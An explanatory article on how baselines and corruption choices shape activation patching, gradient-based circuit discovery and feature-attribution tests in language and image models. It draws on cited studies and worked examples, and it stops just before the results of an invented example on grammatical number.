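The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that each saved activation has a matching position. One pair in Zhang and Nanda's data set of 145 uses the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto, and both prompts are 11 tokens long.

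### What a pair of prompts can find

Patching a component that has the same activation on both prompts has no effect, just as a black pixel gets zero attribution against a black baseline. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts are both in English, concern a location, and call for the name of a city. A head that signals to later layers that the answer is a city may be essential for answering "Paris", but patching between these two prompts can't reveal its role.

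Other pairs reveal other components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give these examples, among others:

| Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | Where the model processes the landmark and recalls its location |
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | Where it represents the language of the prompt |
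| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | What determines which fact it recalls |
| John and Mary … John | John and Mary … Mary | The recipient's name and its position in the sentence |
| John and Mary … John | Mary and John … Mary | The recipient's name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … John | John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |

In the fifth row, the recipient changes from Mary to John but is still the second person mentioned, so patching components that track only the position has no effect.

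Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small confirm that the choice of words to change affects which heads patching detects. The published circuit for indirect object identification includes three main name mover heads, which copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John" to "Mary", patching detected one of the three. When they replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, it detected all three but missed the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. It probably missed them because the patched run still uses the corrupted prompt, which no longer contains "Mary", so heads that only direct attention can't direct it to the right name.

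### Noise or another name

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, recalls facts. They added random noise to the embeddings of the prompt's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", instead of writing a second prompt. They concluded that much of the recall happens in early to middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject.

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with both kinds of corruption, in what they believe was the first systematic study of such choices. Their Gaussian noise was three times as large as the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Symmetric token replacement swapped the subject for a similar one of the same length. When they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with token replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers,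 the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

They say they are not claiming that the results from noise are illusory or inflated. Noise also doesn't always produce sharper peaks. On addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, token replacement concentrated the effect in fewer layers, by a factor of up to four. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

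For indirect object identification, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", and patched each attention head in turn. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average. In the table, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero:

| Corruption | Output measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
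|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Measured by logit difference, the two corruptions lead to different conclusions about only one head, 3.0. The results differ more when measured by probability. Noise then fails to identify two helpful heads and makes head 0.10 appear to hurt performance, although earlier work on the circuit found that it helps. On a clean prompt, head 0.10 attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name has occurred before.

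Zhang and Nanda found that this attention pattern largely disappears under noise. Head 0.10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embeddings directly, and they suspect that the noise puts it and other parts of the model off-distribution. They offer two more pieces of evidence. First, the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the right name on clean prompts. Token replacement preserves this pattern with the two names' roles reversed, but noise splits their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Second, restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers the whole logit difference under token replacement (an effect of 1.04) but only half under noise (0.49).

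The split attention is weak evidence on its own. A reader who can't make out the second name can't tell who received the flowers, so a model that works properly should split its attention between the two names. The failed restoration is better evidence, because the name movers didn't recover even with the S-inhibition heads back at their clean values. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative.

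They also describe the heads detected with noise and with token replacement as mostly disjoint on another task, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year, but these results are less clear-cut. By logit difference, three of the five helpful heads found with token replacement are also found with noise. Noise detects two other helpful heads, and it marks three heads as harmful that token replacement doesn't detect.

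The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if the noise is only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer, which leaves little for a patch to restore.

### Probability or logit difference

Head 11.10 lowers the logit difference, but Zhang and Nanda did not detect it when they corrupted prompts by replacing tokens and measured effects by probability. The corrupted run gave the right name an average probability of only 0.03. Since a probability can't fall below zero, no patch could have an average effect below −0.03. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was −0.027, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. When they used noise instead, the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of 0.13, so it could fall further.

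They tested this explanation by replacing all three names with unrelated ones. The probability of the originally correct name fell to 0.0005. The probability metric then detected neither of the two harmful heads, while logit difference could still detect them.

The output measure also affects where a fact seems to be stored. Zhang and Nanda added up the patching effects over all layers of GPT-2 XL and divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens:

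| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues had concluded that the last token matters most, and this holds under either corruption when the metric is probability. But when the corruption is noise and the metric is logit difference, the middle tokens matter more.

This is probably partly because measuring effects in probability exaggerates the large ones. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers and the corrupted run has a logit difference of −6. A patch that raises it by 3 adds about 4.5 percentage points to the probability of "Paris". A patch that raises it by 6 adds about 50 points, about eleven times as much for twice the change in logit difference.

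Some measures exaggerate even more. An earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J divided the change in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the study's very sharp peaks with token replacement and traced them to the denominator, which was tiny.

"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" recommends logit difference as the metric, which requires a specific wrong answer to compare with the correct one. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in the prompt provides "Rome" as the wrong answer, but adding noise to the Eiffel Tower prompt provides no well-defined answer. To compare the two corruption methods, the paper therefore uses the wrong answer from the token-replacement pair for both.

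### Repairing a run or breaking one

The three-run procedure above patches clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. A researcher can also patch an activation from the Colosseum prompt into a run on the Eiffel Tower prompt and check whether the model still answers correctly. They call this noising, although it requires no random noise. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the component is necessary for it.

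Denoising and noising the same component can give different results. Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model answers correctly only if both are 1 (an AND gate). Denoising A alone has no effect because B is still 0, but noising A alone makes the answer wrong.

If the model answers correctly when either component is 1 (an OR gate), the results reverse. Denoising A alone restores the correct answer, while noising A alone doesn't change it because B is still 1.

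Denoising and noising can give different results because they hold the rest of the model at different values. Denoising A leaves B at its corrupted value, while noising A leaves B at its clean value. The Shapley formula for two features averages these same two comparisons, with A joining first in the denoising case and second in the noising case. The average is ½ for each component in both gates, so Shapley values would reveal both components but not which kind of gate connects them.

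Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate an AND gate with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The corrupted prompts are random English words. Noising shows that the behaviour needs the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects the earlier computation. Restoring a late component can therefore be enough to recover an answer even when earlier components do most of the computation.

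OR gates arise when a model has backup components. If a researcher ablates a name mover head in GPT-2 small, another head partly takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, if the original head had added 3 to the correct token's logit, noising it would lower the logit by only about 0.9.

AND gates may also explain why restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Using Meng and colleagues' original set-up, Zhang and Nanda found that the joint effect of neighbouring MLP layers peaked 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum, while the peak for single layers was weak. They suggest that several layers may carry out one step together, or that restoring them all stops corrupted information from passing between them. A peak at layer 16 is therefore evidence about a group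 of layers rather than about layer 16 alone.

### Gradients instead of patches

Llama-3.2-3B had 20,329 edges in the circuit study described earlier, so patching each one separately would take that many runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) note in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that its edge version, edge attribution patching (EAP), needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

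Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one, $a_e$ the activation on edge $e$, and $M$ the output measure. EAP gives the edge a score of

$$\big[a_e(x) - a_e(x')\big] \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}.$$

This estimate multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to that activation. The gradient can come from either prompt. Wu and colleagues take it from the corrupted prompt, which approximates denoising. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe taking it from the clean prompt, which approximates noising.

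Like a plain gradient on an image, the EAP score can miss an effect if the output is flat at the chosen point. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient over several points between the prompts:

$$\big[a_e(x) - a_e(x')\big] \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}, \qquad x^k = x' + \frac{k}{K}(x - x').$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the prompts' embeddings. This applies the Integrated Gradients formula to activations inside the model, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline where the path starts.

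The two gates show what the averaging does. We can write the AND gate as $AB$ and the OR gate as $A + B - AB$, and let A and B rise together from 0 to 1:

| How A is scored | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient at the corrupted prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Noising | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at the clean prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Average gradient over the path | ½ | ½ |

In this example, each single gradient reproduces one direction of patching exactly. The average finds A in both gates, but it matches neither direction.

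Even when both prompts are ordinary sentences, EAP-IG's path between them passes through inputs that correspond to no text, such as the point halfway between the embeddings of two landmarks. EAP-IG therefore loses some of the advantage that Zhang and Nanda saw in token replacement. A variant, EAP-IG (activations), blends internal activations instead of embeddings, but those blends may never occur in a normal run either.

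Wu and colleagues identify another problem. EAP-IG gives every point on the path equal weight, even if the activation changes mostly on one part of it. Suppose an activation $a$ adds $a^2$ to the output, and it stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises steadily to 1. Patching it changes the output by 1, but EAP-IG gives it a score of only 0.5 because the average includes the zero gradients from the first half. A second activation that adds 0.8 to the output at a steady rate would score 0.8 and rank higher, although patching it changes the output less.

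Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step, which gives the first activation its full score of 1. They prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches in the same order as patching does. They also repeated the search on different samples of 1,000 prompts and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. Across four models and three tasks, the overlap was generally higher for CEAP than for EAP-IG, or about the same.

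Some scores that take little compute don't approximate patching. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Each component of such a model adds directly to the final score, and researchers can read off this contribution without patching. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effects of patching between preferred and rejected answers, using about 695 pairs per model. The average rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027. Patching includes how later layers respond to a component, which a direct contribution leaves out. Nadaf's direct contributions don't use gradients, so the result isn't evidence against EAP or EAP-IG.

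### How much the circuit changes with the baseline

Méloux and colleagues argue that a circuit is a statistical estimate and should be reported with a measure of how much it varies. They tested this with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and year completion. They measured circuit error, which is how often a circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number in at least one of them.

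One experiment on GPT-2 small replaced the corrupted prompt with noise at nine amplitudes, from 0.01 to 5. More noise generally led to higher error and less overlap between circuits. The variation was largest at an amplitude of about 0.2, where the average error was still fairly low. Above 0.5, the circuits became more stable but performed poorly, so agreement between repeated searches doesn't show that the circuit is right.

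At the smallest amplitudes, such as 0.01, the baseline is almost the same as the clean prompt, so the scores mostly measure how sensitive the model is to a tiny change in one direction. They provide little evidence about what happens when the name is missing or different, as in a corrupted prompt.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the replacement activations directly. The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned Llama model with EAP-IG. They found seven circuits for each task with different settings, and the overlap is the Jaccard index with the median one:

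| Task | Replacement | Edges in circuit | Overlap with median circuit | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a year | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| Completing a year | Mean | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Completing a year | Mean for each position | 33 | 0.298 | 0.41 |
| Indirect object | Corrupted prompt | 7 | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| Indirect object | Mean | 7 | 0.182 | 0.72 |
| Indirect object | Mean for each position | 6 | 1.000 | 0.82 |
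| Subject–verb agreement | Corrupted prompt | 25 | 1.000 | 0.75 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Mean | 24 | 0.960 | 0.73 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Mean for each position | 22 | 0.808 | 0.73 |

For the year-completion task, the circuit found with the mean contains all 16 edges found with the corrupted prompt, plus 12 others. For the indirect-object task, the circuit found with the corrupted prompt shares only two edges with the one found with a mean for each position. For subject–verb agreement, the choice of replacement made little difference.

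However, most of these circuits don't reproduce the full model's behaviour. On the indirect-object task, their predictions differ from the model's on 69 to 82 per cent of prompts. The search starts with the 30 highest-scoring edges and adds more only until they form a path from input to output, whether or not the circuit can perform the task. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, it usually stopped with a single edge. That circuit was identical in every sample of prompts, but its stability is little evidence of how the model chooses a verb. The study is good evidence that this search is unstable, but weaker evidence about circuits large enough to reproduce the model's behaviour.

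Changing the prompts also changed the circuits. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561 when Méloux and colleagues redrew prompts at random from an existing data set, 0.790 when they generated new data sets, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. The data sets seem to differ in other ways, which may explain the surprising result that redrawing prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones. For example, the average error on the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.66 with the redrawn prompts and 0.15 with the new ones. The paraphrasing average also excludes the subject–verb agreement task, because the researchers did not paraphrase its prompts.

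Wu and colleagues found a much larger effect of wording on that task. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They also report that different templates activated different circuits on the other two tasks. A search that averages scores over all the templates can hide this, because it returns one circuit even if the model uses several.

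## Whether a test can pick the right baseline

Attributions and circuits both change with the baseline, so an experiment that could identify the best baseline would be useful. For attributions, most researchers use removal tests, in which they remove the highest-scoring features and measure how far the model's output falls. These tests assume that a good attribution finds the features the output depends on most.

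### Deletion and insertion

For an image classifier, a deletion test has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution and rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with a fill, such as black, and record the model's output for the class.
3. Continue down the ranking, replacing more pixels each time, until only the fill is left.
4. Add up the recorded outputs. A low total means that the output fell early, which counts in the attribution's favour.

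An insertion test instead starts with an image made entirely of fill and restores the pixels in order of rank, so a high total is better.

The fill is itself a baseline. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, replacing feature $i$ with the value $c_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - c_i)$, which is also the score that Integrated Gradients gives the feature when the baseline is $c$. An attribution whose baseline matches the fill therefore ranks first the features whose replacement lowers the output most, and no other ranking can do better on the test. The baseline and the fill matched in the LendingClub experiment, where both were the average.

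Take the model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, the input $(4, 14)$ and an average input of $(1, 12)$. The output starts at 26, and lower totals are better:

| Baseline of the attribution | Scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Total with zero as the fill | Total with the average as the fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12 and 14 | 12 | 39 |
| Average | 9 and 2 | 14 | 32 |

Each attribution outperforms the other when the test uses its own baseline. A researcher who ran only one test would conclude that the baseline she had built into it was better.

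Because deep networks aren't linear, matching the test's fill to the baseline doesn't guarantee that the baseline will score best, but it can help. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the blurred baseline scored about as well as the best performers when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

### Eleven fills on the same network

In *Back to the Baseline* (dated June 2024, but appeared in December 2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues measured how much the fill matters. They ran both tests on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, with 14,000 explanations and 11 fills. Some fills added noise, some used a single value such as zero or the mean, and others drew on nearby pixels or kept part of the image's frequency content.

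The deletion ranking of the attribution methods depended heavily on the fill. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't trust it. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's activations. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that weren't off-distribution. An insertion test starts with only fill, so they think it favours whichever attribution produces familiar images fastest. That would make the ranking stable without making it a good measure of what the network relies on.

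In 2024, Stefan Blücher and colleagues proposed a combined score, the insertion score minus the deletion score, and found that it gave more consistent rankings. Picard and colleagues used a wider set of fills and found that the combined score's rankings also changed.

They also analyse linear models. They prove that when removed features are set to zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, a method that averages the output over random masks, get the best deletion totals. All four rank features by $w_i x_i$. When a random number between 0 and 1 is instead added to each removed feature, the input's own values cancel out and only the weights matter, so they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best.

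The second result has the order reversed. The noise averages +0.5, so disturbing a feature with a positive weight raises the expected output. In the example above, disturbing $x_1$ first gives expected outputs of 27.5 and 28, a total of 55.5, while disturbing $x_2$ first gives 54.5. The plain gradient puts $x_1$ first because $x_1$ has the larger weight, so it gets the worse total. It would get the better total if the noise averaged −0.5, and all rankings would get the same total if the noise averaged zero. The paper's broader conclusion still holds, because the best attribution for the same linear model still depends on the fill.

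Picard and colleagues then propose two criteria for the fill itself. It should remove information, which they measure by how far the logits shrink as the fill covers the image, and it should not push the image off-distribution. None of the existing fills did well on both, and those that removed more information also pushed images further off-distribution. Most fills also weren't neutral, since the network confidently predicted a class even for images that contained only fill.

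Their own baseline is an image made for each model. An optimiser keeps the strength of every spatial frequency at the average for the data set and adjusts only the phases, which determine where edges and shapes appear:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\|^2.$$

Here $r$ holds the fixed strengths and $\varphi$ holds the phases. $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into pixels, and $f_\ell$ gives the activations that enter the last layer. If those activations reach zero, the logits equal the last layer's bias terms. In the tests, this image gave a better trade-off between the two criteria than the existing fills.

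That result is partly built in, because the optimiser pushes the network's final activations towards zero and both criteria depend on those activations. As Picard and colleagues note, an image with activations of exactly zero can't be farther from the training data than the length of the shortest training activation. But this limit applies only to the complete baseline image, and nearly every step of a deletion test uses a photograph with pieces of the baseline pasted into it. The new image doesn't remove the circularity either, because an attribution that used it as a baseline would still have an advantage in a test that used it as the fill.

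### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

Even if the fill favoured no method, the output could fall either because the model lost information it needed or because it responded badly to an input unlike anything in its training data.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the second effect can be. ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to recover about 63 of the 76 lost points. Most of the original fall occurred because the network had not been trained on such images.

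Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, instead examined a network's predictions. Blacking out square patches of ImageNet photographs shifted ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle. The network classified one masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the grid of black squares resembles. With a quarter of the image masked, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original class.

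This missingness bias, as Jain and colleagues call it, affects attributions as well as tests. LIME scores the regions of an image by switching them on and off in many combinations. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different colours filling the switched-off regions, and compared the top regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones. A removal test couldn't identify the good explanations, since removing the regions chosen by ResNet-50's own explanation changed its predictions about as quickly as removing those chosen by another network's explanation, or regions chosen at random.

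Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal made a related argument in their 2021 work on text. As Picard and colleagues summarise it, a model's response to an off-distribution input depends on its random starting weights and other built-in tendencies, which users don't expect an explanation to reflect. For example, two classifiers might agree on every real film review but respond differently to a review with half its words blanked out, because they weren't trained on reviews with blanks. The same word could then get different scores in the two models, even if both had learned the same things about reviews.

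### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution was to train the network on images that contain the fill. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three image data sets and trained five networks on each altered version.

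They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a deliberately reversed ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, so the worst possible ranking looked useful. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

On photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline all did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. Two variants did far better than random. One averages squared scores over noisy copies of the image, and the other takes the variance of the scores.

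These results are hard to interpret because, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network isn't the one that produced the attributions. Picard and colleagues use the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution would mark the snow. If ROAR removed the snow, the new network could learn to recognise the dog instead, so accuracy would not fall and the correct attribution would look worthless. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every redundant source of information is gone, which is why they measure it at several levels of removal. In the husky case, that helps only if the attribution ranks the dog high enough for it to be removed too.

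The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If an attribution marks exactly the dog's pixels, the retrained network's input contains a dog-shaped patch of average colour. This could make a precise attribution look worse than one that marks pixels at random.

ROAR also seems to favour smooth attribution maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and found that two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than the paper's own. Smoothing the paper's own map brought its result close to theirs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing a solid region destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels.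 Blurring a map can therefore improve its result without adding any information about the model.

### Masks, missing patches and generated fills

Jain and colleagues tried a form of retraining that takes less compute. They trained one ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches blacked out and used it for all their tests. Its predictions became much more stable when patches were removed, and its own LIME explanations outperformed the alternatives. Random masks also avoid the dog-shaped hole, since their positions have nothing to do with the class. But the mask-trained network is still a different network from the original, so its explanations describe the model in use only if the developer deploys the mask-trained version.

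Vision transformers can avoid both the fill and the retraining. They divide an image into patches and process each as a token, so Jain and colleagues left out the tokens for the missing patches. The transformer often kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were gone, and otherwise tended to choose a related class. Its LIME explanations were identical for all eight fill colours, but only because dropping patches uses no fill colour. The better evidence for these explanations is that removing the patches they ranked highest changed the transformer's predictions faster than removing those ranked highest by explanations from a ResNet or from a second transformer trained with a different random seed. Dropping patches still compares the image with a reference state, an image with fewer patches, and it works only for models that accept incomplete inputs.

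A generative model can instead fill the hole with something plausible, which keeps the image closer to real photographs. Picard and colleagues object that the replacement may restore the information the test was meant to remove. In the husky example, a generator that uses the rest of the picture would replace snow with more snow. The classifier's output would barely change, so the snow would seem not to matter.

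Their objection is sound if the aim is to find out whether the classifier uses snow. But a generated fill shows what a region adds to what the rest of the image already reveals. Conditional Shapley values treat absence in much the same way. For this purpose, a small change is the right result, because the rest of the photograph already implies that the missing area was snowy.

### Unfamiliar activations

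Interventions inside a model raise the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that mixing two natural activations can easily produce an unnatural one. If a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1, then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. The paper proves that such combinations exist for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

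They also found that three common techniques produce activations that diverge from natural ones. One adds the difference between two groups' average activations, and another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for directions whose values can be swapped between prompts to produce an expected answer.

Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the change has no effect downstream. Grant and colleagues call divergence "pernicious" when it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use.

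Their example is a small circuit that adds up three hidden units and chooses class A if the total is positive. In one natural state of class A, the first unit contributes 0.25, and in the other, the second contributes 0.5. The total is zero in both natural states of class B, and the third unit is inactive in all four states. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes to the class B states, and both change to class A, as she expected. But one changes only because the third unit now contributes 0.5. She can't tell from the output that the circuit never reaches class A that way on its own.

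To confirm the diagnosis, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest weighted average of natural class A states. The effect then disappears, which they take as evidence that divergence caused it. In this circuit, however, the nearest such point is the midpoint between the two class A states, which scores zero. The other altered state, which reached class A through the ordinary first unit, would move to the same midpoint and lose its effect too. The check therefore can't separate the two cases here, because an average of real activations doesn't have to behave like any of them.

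A harmful change can also go undetected until the context changes, and testing every context is infeasible. In an extended version of the circuit, the same altered state leads to class A in some contexts and to an unrelated class C in others, even though no natural state would lead to C in those contexts.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls the altered activations towards natural ones with the same intended meaning. At low strengths, the penalty reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering accuracy. They caution that smaller divergence doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, and offer no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

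Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations could serve as such a method. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

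Liu and Chen scored each detector by how well it separated successes that depended on a planted pathway from genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on any task. They suggest that the planted pathways let small, typical-looking changes alter the decision, while genuine successes often need larger ones.

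Checking the effects on later neurons worked better. Their own test limits those neurons to the ranges they show in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in only some of those cases.

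Liu and Chen also applied the test to unmodified models. At most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. That is reassuring about hidden pathways that use such neurons, but the same check had caught at most 2.6 per cent of the planted cases that involved only unusual combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when they barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30 per cent of its successes on subject–verb agreement relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. They can't confirm that those successes used the wrong mechanism, because there was no planted pathway to switch off.

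Grant and colleagues stress that harm depends on the claim being made. An engineer who only wants to show that a direction can control the model's answer may not care if the effect occurs through an unusual pathway. A researcher who claims that the model normally uses that direction to choose its answer also needs evidence about the pathway.

### What measurement can settle

Researchers can run the model on a baseline and record the output, train a new classifier to see how much information survives the removal, and calculate the baseline's distance from real inputs or activations. These checks can rule out a baseline like the climate network's map of 0°C everywhere.

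Which properties matter depends on the question, though. Removing information is sensible when the comparison is with knowing nothing. But when a refused applicant needs to be compared with an approved one, the approved applicant's record is supposed to be informative, and a test that favored empty baselines would reject it. Similarly, a test that favored closeness to real data could reject zero ablation, even for an engineer who plans to delete the attention head.

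More than one baseline may also pass every relevant check. Even if the climate network's baseline maps for 1850–1880 and 2070–2100 were equally realistic, no deletion score could show which was right, because researchers would use them to answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey write that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. That is true of these two maps, but it goes too far if one of the baselines fails a check that matters for the question.

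## How to choose, justify and report a baseline

Tests can rule a baseline out, but they can't tell a researcher which comparison her conclusion needs. She has to decide that before she measures anything, and the rest of the procedure follows from her decision:

1. Write the question as "why this rather than that?" Without the second half, readers will supply a comparison of their own.
2. Choose a baseline that realises the second half. If the question is why the bank refused an applicant rather than approving her, the baseline has to be an applicant, or a group of applicants, whom the bank approved.
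3. Work out what the baseline removes, what it keeps, and whether the model has met such values before. If it removes more than the question covers, the effect will include things the question isn't about. If it keeps part of what the question is about, the effect will be too small. If the values are unfamiliar, the effect may only show how the model reacts to strange inputs.
4. Repeat the measurement with other baselines that fit the same question. The bank approved many applicants, and a reason that holds against only one of them doesn't explain the refusal.
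5. Word the claim so that it covers only the inputs, outputs and baselines in the tests. A different baseline could have given a different result.

People who ask about a prediction usually have an alternative in mind, as *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) assumes, but they may not state it, so the researcher may have to ask. Writing the question out also helps her notice when a default baseline doesn't fit it. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), ordinary Shapley values explain why the output is $f(x)$ rather than the average output, but there may be no input that produces the average. If a model gives half of all applicants a score of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the attributions explain why an applicant scored 0.9 rather than 0.5, a score no applicant receives.

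The choice of baseline depends on the question being asked, so general advice for each type of data isn't enough. Sarpong and Commey write that an all-zero baseline is almost always wrong for images, and they prefer a blurred or average image. But an engineer has good reason to use a black image when asking what a security camera's classifier loses if the lights fail.

If the question calls for a group of baselines, the researcher also has to check that the average score represents the group. Merrick and Taly explained a surprisingly low prediction from a model of who earns more than \$50,000. With the whole data set as the baseline, capital gains had an average score of only −0.03. Merrick and Taly then grouped the people in the data set by the scores each produced as the baseline. In the largest group, with 55.3 per cent of the people, every feature scored close to zero. The overall average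 almost completely hid another group, with 4.4 per cent of the people, in which capital gains scored −0.70, about three quarters of the difference in output.

### An invented study of grammatical number

In a made-up example, a researcher suspects that one attention head carries information about whether a noun is singular or plural. Half of her prompts are like "The keys on the table", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". The other half are like "The key on the table", after which it should prefer "is". She measures the logit difference, which is the correct verb's logit minus the wrong verb's. In the intact model, this difference is 4.0 on both kinds of prompt.

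She replaces the head's output with four baselines in turn and records how far the lead falls. A negative number means that it rises.

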